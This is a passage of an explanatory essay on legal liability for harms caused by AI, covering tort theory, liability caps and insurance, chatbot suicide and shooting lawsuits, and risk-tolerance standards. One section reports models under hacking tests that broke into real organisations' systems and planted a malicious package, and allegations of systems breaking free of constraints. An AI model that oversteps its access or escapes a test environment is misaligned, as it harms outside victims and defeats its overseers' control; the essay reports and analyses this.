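The court said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without any carelessness and the ship had drifted into another dock. A coding agent that unexpectedly disrupts a hospital seems closer to that case, because the developer did not choose to sacrifice the hospital. The ruling therefore does not seem to support making the developer pay if it acted reasonably in releasing a useful model.

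*Vincent* would apply more directly to a developer that learned its agent was damaging one hospital's network but kept the agent running because switching it off would interrupt emergency services elsewhere. That might be the right decision, and it should not lead to punishment. But the developer would have protected some people at the hospital's expense, so the hospital would have a strong claim to compensation.

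One could answer that a developer also makes a choice when it releases a model with a known 0.4% chance of a disruption. It knows that someone may suffer, though not who. This is a reasonable moral argument for compensation, but it goes further than the decision in *Vincent*.

### Is it fair to make a blameless developer pay?

#### Risks that run one way

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American law professor George Fletcher offered a principle that covers both *Vincent* and *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English case about the burst reservoir. He distinguishes reciprocal risks, which people impose on each other to roughly the same degree, from nonreciprocal ones. Two aircraft flying near each other create reciprocal risks of a collision. The risk an aircraft poses to the houses below it is nonreciprocal, because the people in them do not endanger the aircraft.

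Fletcher argues that people should bear losses from reciprocal risks themselves, as part of living with others, but have a right to compensation for losses from nonreciprocal ones. The risk in *Rylands* was nonreciprocal because the mine owner had no reservoir that could flood his neighbour. If both had run mills with reservoirs in a district where reservoirs were common, strict liability would only have replaced each owner's risk of being flooded with a risk of having to pay for a flood.

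On this view, the usefulness of the activity does not affect liability. Fletcher points out that strict liability generally applies to reasonable risks that a court would not prohibit. The neighbours cannot stop the activity, but they can claim compensation when it harms them. Fletcher does allow excuses, for example if the defendant could not have known about the risk.

German traffic law largely fits Fletcher's theory. A pedestrian can claim from a vehicle's keeper even if the keeper did nothing wrong. When two keepers' cars collide, section 17 of the *Road Traffic Act* excludes liability between them if the accident was unavoidable even with all due care and did not result from a defect or failure in the vehicle. The two keepers exposed each other to the ordinary dangers of driving, while the pedestrian exposed the keeper to very little danger.

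Fletcher's principle strongly supports a claim by a hospital that has never used the coding agent. The hospital creates no comparable danger for the developer, and a developer that has measured a 0.4% risk cannot say it was unaware of the risk. The principle becomes less clear as agents spread. If nearly every organisation runs agents that can damage other organisations' systems, a mishap between two of them looks more like a collision between cars. That might be a reason for users not to sue one another over unavoidable accidents. It is a weaker reason to protect the developer, because one faulty model can endanger thousands of organisations, none of which can endanger the developer in a similar way.

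Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity itself. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity.

In the basic hospital example, these considerations also favour the hospital. The developer could have kept the agent off the market, while the hospital had no say in the release and gets little from it. Slavny's approach gives a different answer if the hospital had ignored warnings for a year and left its network open to any intruder. The risk would still be nonreciprocal, but the hospital could easily have avoided it. A sensible law would reduce its compensation, as German traffic law does when the victim was partly at fault.

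#### Those who profit should pay

Another common argument is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. The owner of a gasworks should not keep the income while the neighbours pay for the explosions. Likewise, the developer of the coding agent should not keep its profit while the hospitals bear the remaining losses.

But profit alone cannot be the reason. A developer might lose money on a model it sold too cheaply, and a hospital harmed by that model would have just as good a claim. The developer's customers also benefit from the agent, perhaps more than the developer does.

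The argument is more convincing if it concerns everyone who benefits, because a large loss can ruin one hospital but would cost each of a million customers very little. The developer is well placed to collect the money because, unlike the bystander, it sells the agent and can include the expected cost of accidents in the price.

#### The public benefits too

In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. A New York court refused to make the boiler's owners pay without proof of fault. It reasoned that society must have factories, dams and railways, and that the neighbour received his compensation through "the general good, in which he shares", and through his right to put the same things on his own land.

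*The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that this way of thinking runs throughout American tort law. On its account, when an activity benefits only the person who carries it on, courts make that person pay for harm from nonreciprocal risks. When the activity also benefits the public, courts weigh costs and benefits, much as in the Hand formula. In one of the article's examples, a father rents a bouncy castle for his daughter's birthday, and it blows away and does $2,000 of damage next door. He must pay unless such castles are common in the neighbourhood, however much the children enjoyed it. Courts treat an airline more leniently when a briefcase falls from an overhead locker, because air travel benefits the public.

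Frontier AI would presumably fall into the public category, which favours developers. But the injured person in the airline example was a passenger, and public benefit has not always defeated a bystander's claim. Fletcher notes that the *Restatement* of his day made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, although aviation was as useful to the public then as it is now.

The argument that the general good compensates the victim is also weak for large losses. Suppose the coding agent brings external benefits of $10 million a year. Even if a single hospital group received all of them, it would need 200 years to recover a $2 billion loss. A hospital's right to train its own frontier model also has little practical value.

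A better argument for the developers is that a duty to pay for all the harm could keep useful models off the market. This is a reason to limit what the developer pays, but it does not show that the hospital should bear the rest. If the public wants the agent for its wider benefits, it could contribute through a fund.

### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Cristian Trout, who works at a company that insures AI risks, has proposed something close to the nuclear model. Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, restates his proposal that developers' liability should be "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow class of catastrophes. The developer would pay without proof of fault, but only up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. The class covers sudden, rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of damage and hurt people who are not customers. One of his examples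 is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down.

This would give a clear claim to the bystanders whom products liability protects least, and it would cover models that nobody has sold. The ordinary rules would still apply to everyday failures, such as bad advice to a customer.

The level of the cap matters a great deal. In the hospital example, suppose the developer owes at most a certain amount for each disruption and can pay it:

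| Cap on the developer's liability | Developer's choice | Paid to the hospitals after a $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Releases without safeguard A | $600 million |
| $1 billion | Releases with safeguard A | $1 billion |
| No cap | Does not release | No release, so no loss |

With a cap of $1 billion, the developer expects to pay $4 million a year if it installs A, which leaves it $1 million in profit. Without A, it would expect to pay $10 million and earn nothing. A cap of $600 million is too low, because the developer would skip A for the same reason as a developer with only $600 million to lose.

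The $1 billion cap works as a subsidy of $4 million a year, which the hospitals pay unless a public fund covers the remaining loss. Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on the agent's external benefits. A legislature would have to set the cap without knowing how large those benefits are, and developers would argue for a low cap.

Exclusive liability is also harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor's owner controls nearly everything that happens there. A careless company that gives an AI agent unlimited access to a hospital's computers may contribute more to any resulting harm than the developer does, but under an exclusive rule the victims could not sue that company. Trout relies on what he sees as growing agreement among scholars that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, but he does not defend that claim himself. The claim seems least plausible for published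 weights, where the developer would have to pay for harm caused by copies that other people had altered. One solution would be to have the developer pay the victim first and then recover part of the money from the careless company.

### When do insurers make an activity safer?

A strict rule is of limited use if the developer cannot pay, so proposals of this kind usually require insurance. But insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout considers when insurers do enough to outweigh it.

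Insurers can charge safer companies less, inspect them, refuse to cover dangerous practices and pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But some insurers have set premiums too low to win customers, or accepted completed checklists as proof of safety. Some have helped their customers hide information that might be useful in a lawsuit.

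The hospital example shows why it matters how insurers set premiums. Suppose the developer has only $600 million, liability is capped at $1 billion, and the law requires insurance for the full amount. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $10 million a year without safeguard A and $4 million with it. The developer saves $6 million by spending $5 million, so it installs A. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, A saves the developer nothing, so it leaves A out. Insurance then guarantees the hospitals some compensation but makes a disruption more likely.

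In Trout's view, insurers can do the most good where companies have little other reason to prevent harm. Companies already have a reason to prevent common product accidents, because customers avoid products that often hurt them. Rare disasters that harm outsiders give companies no such regular warning. Managers may expect to leave before one happens, and founders may be too optimistic to think about it. An insurer, whose business is estimating risks, can charge the company this year for the risk of a disaster that may be years away.

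He finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to take liability seriously. He is more concerned that they are racing for customers, and that competitors share the benefits of the safety research a company pays for. These problems exist even if a developer could pay for a large accident. His conclusion fits a $2 billion hospital disruption better than the trillion-dollar disasters that Ramakrishnan imagines, which no developer or insurer could cover.

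Trout doubts that the market will produce the right kind of insurance without help. He recommends a law that requires cover only for catastrophes and encourages the main developers to use one specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. A single insurer would not have to lower its standards to keep customers, and it could pay for research that helps all of them. The law would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would then stay with the developer.

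His employer could profit from such a law, though it did not fund the paper. An insurer owned by the developers might also be reluctant to shut down a profitable model, since its owners would lose the income. Even an independent insurer would have to price coverage for accidents that have never happened. Trout expects experienced insurers to charge more when a risk is uncertain, which would at least give developers a reason to find out how dangerous their models are.

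Private insurers may not be willing to cover enough of the loss. After nearly seventy years of commercial nuclear power, the most they offer for an American reactor site is $500 million, a quarter of the loss in the hospital example. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. With safeguard A, a disruption would happen only about once in 250 years, so the required capital might not cover it. A law that relied on insurance would therefore still have to specify who pays when the insurer's money runs out.

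## What has happened when AI models have caused harm?

Most lawsuits against AI developers over injuries and deaths concern chatbots. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) reports that by May 2026 none of the American civil cases had produced a judgment against a company. Most of the details below are therefore allegations that no court has tested.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

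Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become addicted to the app and that the company had recklessly released it to teenagers.

The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she accepted that the app was a product as long as the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it. Under this approach, a missing age check could be a defect, but a character's gloomy opinions probably could not. The distinction is hard to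 apply to a chatbot because its designers shape what it tends to say.

The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that sided with the defence on this point, calls her analysis of it cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway did dismiss the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, which Futurism notes is difficult to prove when the person who suffered it has died.

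The parties settled in 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective, whether its makers had been careless or whether it had caused the death. Conway's ruling may persuade other judges, but a trial judge's decision does not bind them.

#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict products liability and negligence. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the parents can still try to prove that OpenAI was careless.

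The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company prioritized keeping him engaged. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the court that the chatbot had told the teenager more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT.

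Many similar suits followed. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the strict products liability claims would fail.

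The National Law Review contrasts two earlier California rulings, both from 2023, on whether social media platforms are products. In one, a state court dismissed a negligent design claim because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. In the other, a federal court refused to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed function separately. The second approach suits chatbots better, since a judge could treat an age check or an alert system as part of a product without deciding whether a conversation is one.

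#### First County Bank v. OpenAI

In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. In the state case *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced Soelberg's delusions about his mother. Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal case. OpenAI argued that the federal case should stop because of the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal dispute. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

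Fletcher's argument about one-sided risks supports Adams's estate much more strongly than the estate of her son, Soelberg. Soelberg chose to use ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that he was partly responsible for what happened. Adams, if the allegations are true, was a bystander who could not have heeded a warning on his screen or switched to another chatbot.

#### Were these permitted risks?

The conditions that German criminal law sets for a permitted risk are useful for examining these cases, even though the families are seeking compensation in American courts.

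OpenAI knew of the risk in general terms. It programmed ChatGPT to recommend help to people in crisis, so it must have expected some people in crisis to use ChatGPT. It probably did not foresee Adam Raine's particular conversations, but German courts would not require that.

It is more doubtful whether the precautions were adequate. OpenAI relies on the many times ChatGPT recommended help, whereas the parents say it should have ended the conversations. If OpenAI's systems did detect the danger, the company is like the driver who keeps to the speed limit but believes a pedestrian is about to step out. Its general precautions may have been reasonable for an ordinary user but inadequate for this one. An automatic flag that no employee read is weaker evidence of knowledge than a driver's own belief, but a company that builds a flagging system should decide what happens when it detects danger.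 Ending the conversation might not be the safest response, since it could leave a desperate person alone. A court would need evidence from clinicians about which responses work.

The warnings became harder to ignore as the lawsuits accumulated. In one of the coordinated cases, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son Mathias and romanticised death. Mathias died in April 2026, about eight months after the Raines had sued. His father says that ChatGPT neither stopped the conversation nor alerted the emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families in such cases, told The Star that newer versions of ChatGPT had more safeguards, though he would not call them adequate. Adding safeguards may not be enough to avoid liability, since the leather-spray directors were convicted even though their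 company had changed its recipe.

The comparison with the leather spray is weaker on causation. The German court could rule out every other cause of the users' lung injuries, but suicide usually has several causes. ChatGPT also has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. The number of lawsuits is therefore not enough to show that ChatGPT is dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or compare versions of the model with different safeguards.

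German criminal law adds another obstacle, because a person who carelessly contributes to someone's free and responsible suicide is not guilty of negligent killing. That rule may not apply to a child or to someone with a serious mental illness, whose decision may not have been free in the legal sense.

OpenAI gained users and revenue, but the people who died had also found its chatbot useful. Mathias Habib, for example, first used it for schoolwork and photo captions. Those benefits can justify offering a chatbot to teenagers, but not adding features that merely keep a distressed teenager talking. If the families prove that OpenAI added such features despite knowing the danger, it will struggle to argue that the harm was a residual risk.

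#### Lawsuits by the states

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026 and in September asked a court to restrict ChatGPT in the state immediately. On 14 October, eight more states announced lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these eight suits, though filed separately, shared lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. The nine suits are therefore less independent than their number suggests, and a judge should not treat the repetition as extra evidence.

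### A criminal investigation

Uthmeier went further than the other attorneys general in April 2026, when he announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that had killed two people and wounded six a year earlier. Investigators say the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT which weapon and ammunition to use, and when and where he would find the most people, and that it answered. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Fortune (2026) that the company was not responsible. There has been no public report of charges against OpenAI.

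Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. That comparison leaves out a prosecutor's main difficulty, which is proving that someone at OpenAI had the required state of mind even though no employee took part in Ikner's conversations.

#### Helping the gunman

The investigation relies on a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that American prosecutors must usually show that the helper's purpose was to make the crime succeed, not just that the helper knew criminals were using a service.

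Two federal cases show the difference. The website Backpage carried advertisements for prostitution. Its staff edited the advertisements to hide what was for sale and coached customers on getting past the site's rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a court convicted three more. FedEx, by contrast, delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but treated the pharmacies like any other customers. The government dropped its case four days into the trial.

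OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. It offers the same chatbot to everyone, and nothing public suggests that it wanted anyone to commit a shooting. Unless investigators find something extraordinary in its files, this theory will probably fail. Permissible risk would not matter to the theory either way, since nobody may deliberately help with a murder.

#### Carelessness and recklessness

Lawyers who spoke to The Star said the more plausible charges are criminal negligence and recklessness. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that people at OpenAI ignored, or inexcusably failed to notice, a serious danger that ChatGPT would help someone commit violence. They would also have to connect that failure to the deaths, even though Ikner himself decided to shoot.

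Just Security describes three cases that indicate how high the bar is:

- Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people. Prosecutors argued that managers had known of the flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted the company.
- A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.
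- In California, Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle or train the dogs. A jury convicted her of crimes including second-degree murder, and California's Supreme Court later held that a person can be guilty of that crime if she knew that her conduct endangered someone's life.

Knoller had been warned specifically about the animals that killed. OpenAI certainly knew in general that people might ask its model about violence, but there was general knowledge in the Uber case too. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, thinks a convincing case would need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists the state's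 demands, which include OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others, and every change to those policies over about two years.

*Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) compares Florida's investigation of OpenAI with a recent civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable. The evidence in that case included repeated warnings about specific failures in Meta's systems for protecting children, and design choices that Meta continued despite those warnings. A similar record at OpenAI would make a charge of recklessness realistic, but if the documents show that staff discussed the danger, tested for it and fixed what they could, they will help the defence.

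This part of the case closely resembles a question of permissible risk, because a court would have to ask whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough given how useful the chatbot is. Someone who asks when a student building is busiest may be planning to hand out leaflets, and a model that treated every such question as a threat would be of little use. The threat would be easier to recognise if Ikner asked, in a single conversation, about both weapons and finding the most victims. Whether OpenAI could reasonably have recognised it depends on the wording and order of his questions.

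OpenAI has already raised this defence against a woman who is suing it over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the plaintiff cannot prove carelessness in a civil court, Florida is very unlikely to prove a crime.

Closer monitoring might have caught the gunman, but Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, asked Central Florida Public Media (2026) how far people want AI companies to watch their conversations and guess whether they are planning crimes. A duty to report suspicious users would affect millions of innocent people. Any judgement about which precautions the law should require has to consider the effect on them, and a jury that has just heard about a massacre may give it too little weight.

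In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. This may mean he doubts that existing law is enough.

### Models under test that entered real systems

In the chatbot cases, people disagree about whether the model caused the harm. Causation was much clearer in several incidents developers disclosed in 2026, in which models being tested got into outside organisations' computers.

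Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its Claude models were taking tests of their hacking ability and had been told that their environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model also put a malicious package into a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

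OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Florida's attorney general makes broader, unproven allegations in his request to restrict ChatGPT. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports his claims that OpenAI's systems broke free of their constraints, hacked into other organisations' servers and infiltrated government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

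Both developers must have known the danger in general terms. A hacking test checks whether a model can break into computers, so it is obvious that the model might break into real ones if it can reach them. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues had used almost this situation, a computer worm escaping from a test, as an example of possible negligence.

Anthropic's position on precautions looks weak. Anyone testing dangerous software should isolate it and then check that the isolation works, for example by confirming that the test machine cannot reach an outside address. The burden of such a check is small compared with the damage a capable model could do. The check mattered more because the models had been told that nothing was real, which removed one reason for them to hold back. A careful organisation can still slip occasionally, but four incidents suggest that the checks were inadequate.

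A model's escape from a carefully built test environment by an unknown route is a better candidate for residual risk. If OpenAI's model escaped that way, the company's defence would be stronger than Anthropic's, at least for the first escape. OpenAI would still have to show that it had limited what the model could reach and that someone was watching. Florida's claim that OpenAI sometimes did not know about the intrusions is therefore important, because a developer that does not notice an intrusion cannot stop the model or warn the victim.

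Anthropic published its first account on 30 July 2026, and later disclosed another incident and assessed the models' behaviour. Publishing helps other developers avoid the same mistake, and counts in Anthropic's favour. It also raises the standard for every developer. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Some of these intrusions may have happened before anyone had published a warning, but a developer that runs a hacking test today without verifying the isolation cannot claim that it had no warning.

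Testing benefits the public as well as the developer, because it can reveal a dangerous ability before criminals can use it. But the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part, and they gained little more than anyone else. A test in an isolated environment would have produced much the same knowledge, so the benefits of testing cannot justify the connection to the internet. In Anthropic's case at least, the risk was probably not permitted.

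That does not make anyone at Anthropic a criminal. American computer-crime law generally punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and the staff believed the models were in a simulation. Unless an intrusion had injured someone, a prosecutor in the United States or Germany would have little to charge, however poor the precautions were.

The victims' claims for compensation are also uncertain. The developers were testing the models and had not sold the copies that did the damage, so American products liability would not apply. Negligence covers testing, but if a company only had to pay investigators to search its network, its loss may be purely financial, and courts often allow no claim for that. The richer duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes would allow such a claim, because a human who did what the models did would have committed a crime.

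### How jurors might divide the blame

If one of these cases reaches an American jury, the jurors may have to divide the fault among several people and companies, but they cannot assign any to the AI model. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the blame they would have preferred to put on the model.

They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases:

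- Criminals clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fake a kidnapping, and her husband pays without checking.
- A man gets a weight-loss plan from an AI model and gives it to a friend with kidney problems, who ignores the advice to see a doctor.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI model, which leaks it.
- An AI system deletes business files from a shared server, whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

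Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again without it.

At first, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. They blamed it most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of answers) and the deleted files (37%), and least often for the weight-loss plan (10%). Blame varied little with how much participants saw the AI systems they used in daily life as having plans or feelings.

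Three participants illustrate what happened next. All of them had originally given 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The last two columns apply their second answers to a loss of $100,000, under a rule that reduces the victim's compensation by her own share of the fault:

| Participant | Victim's fault | Deployer's fault | User's fault | Victim's total claim | Deployer's own share |
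|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant moved all of the AI system's fault to the deployer. The second kept the other three shares in roughly the same proportions. The third assigned the deployer less fault than before, although the deployer's system had leaked the manuscript. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim receives $55,000 under the first participant's verdict but $30,000 under the third's.

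Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) moved at least part of its fault to the victim or the user. But this figure includes people like the second participant, who merely scaled up everyone's share. Their answers count as leakage only on the assumption that the deployer should absorb all of the system's fault, which courts have yet to settle. When the researchers allowed for scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share.

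The lower figure is better evidence, but some participants would have changed their answers a little without any prompt, and some of those changes would have gone against the victim or the user by chance. A control group that divided the fault twice without ever seeing the AI system as an option would show how much of the 27% comes from removing that option. The study does show that many people do not automatically treat a model's fault as its deployer's.

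In a third round, the researchers tested whether people adjust their view of the facts to reach the payment they want. Under some American rules, the payment changes abruptly at a threshold of fault. For example, a victim may receive nothing if she is at least 50% at fault. Participants learned about such a rule and saw a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from people who had learned only about rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, so the victim could still recover, and gave nearly the same reasons as before.

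Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could safely make careless deployers and users of AI jointly liable. Each would then be liable for the victim's whole claim, so the third participant's victim could collect $75,000 from the deployer even if the user were bankrupt. They think jurors would seldom invent fault by a deployer to help a victim. Joint liability would not help victims when the blame had moved to them alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. Participants also were not told whether the user could pay. Jurors in a real trial against OpenAI or Google would know that the company is rich, and might be more tempted to find it slightly at fault.

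The participants also read short descriptions alone at home, without hearing from lawyers, experts or other jurors. Their percentages had to add up to 100, so they could not answer that everyone had taken reasonable care. A real jury can find that no defendant was negligent, the verdict a careful developer would hope for, but the experiment could not measure how often jurors would do so.

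## Who should set the permitted level of risk, and should compliance protect a developer?

When a jury clears a developer, it decides how much risk was acceptable, but only for one case and only after someone was hurt. The developer of the hypothetical coding agent wants to know before release whether a 0.4% yearly chance of disrupting a hospital network is too high. In some other fields, regulators have published figures that help answer this kind of question.

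### The British bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, traces the regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended them to other industries. The boundaries are a person's chance of being killed by the activity in a year:

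| Region | Chance of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Lower the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep it there |

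The public's limit is lower because workers usually know about the danger and get paid for facing it.

In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. That is stricter than the Hand formula, which does not require safeguard B in the hospital example because B costs $6 million a year and prevents only $4 million of expected loss. HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but B's ratio of 1.5 to 1 seems too low. A British inspector would probably insist on B, and would not accept the excuse that it turned the developer's profit into a loss, because the duty does not depend on what a particular company can afford.

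The bands for individuals don't account for how many people die at once. Suppose that a disruption would kill 100 patients and that the hospitals treat 500,000 people a year. With safeguard A alone, each patient's chance of dying this way is about 1 in 1.25 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. But HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents at a single industrial site, which says that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. With A alone, the agent would kill 100 people about once in 250 years, 20 times too often. Even with B, it would do so once in 500 years. If the guideline applied to software, the developer would have to find a much better safeguard or keep the agent away from hospitals.

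These figures are guidelines, and the limits vary. HSE says in its nuclear document that people accept some industrial hazards more readily than others. Some engineers also object to the common practice of calculating a plant's risk and comparing the result with a target (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*).

In Britain, the regulator, HSE, chose the boundaries between regions of risk after publishing a draft and receiving more than 150 responses, many on behalf of several interested parties. The company that runs a plant then has to show which region the plant is in and why it can't reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

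### Why a model's risk is hard to measure

Engineers at a chemical plant know roughly how often valves, pumps and alarms fail, and can combine those rates to estimate how often gas will escape. A foundation model has no parts with known failure rates. Its developer may also replace it within months, before anyone has much experience of how it fails.

Testing is of limited help. To be 95% confident that a model fails seriously in fewer than 1 in a million tasks, a developer needs about 3 million test tasks with no serious failures. The tests must also resemble real use, which is difficult because customers keep finding new uses and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Even a failure rate of 1 in a million could be far too high, because an agent that carries out a billion tasks a year would fail seriously about a thousand times.

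The risk of misuse is even harder to measure, because the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and what else they can obtain, none of which is a property of the model. A developer can measure how much a model improves a novice's performance on a laboratory task, but converting that result into a yearly number of deaths requires several uncertain assumptions.

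Even if a developer could produce such a number, HSE's bands for individual risk would not be enough to judge it. They were meant for hazards that affect a limited number of workers and neighbours, whereas a frontier model might endanger everyone. If each of 8 billion people faced a risk of 1 in a million a year, the bottom of the tolerable region, about 8,000 people would be expected to die every year. At 1 in 10,000, the top of the region for the public, the figure would be 800,000, which few people would call tolerable. A standard for frontier models would therefore have to limit total harm as well as each person's risk.

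*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that regulators can place a risk in the unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable band even if no one can quantify it. For ordinary hazards, HSE relies heavily on established good practice. Where the danger is poorly understood, it expects companies to plan for credible worst cases. Planning for worst cases suits frontier AI better because the industry has little established practice to copy.

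### Existing standards for frontier developers

A court looking for a standard of care for frontier developers would now find several documents, but few indicate how much risk is acceptable.

**The EU AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which was published in July 2025, gives the details. A developer can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what would make each systemic risk acceptable, leave a safety margin and hold a model back if it fails their criteria. Of these documents, the code comes closest to setting a permitted level of risk. But each developer proposes its own criteria, so two companies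 could follow the code and accept quite different risks.

**American state laws.** California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains in its summary of existing law. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does not limit how likely such a harm may be.

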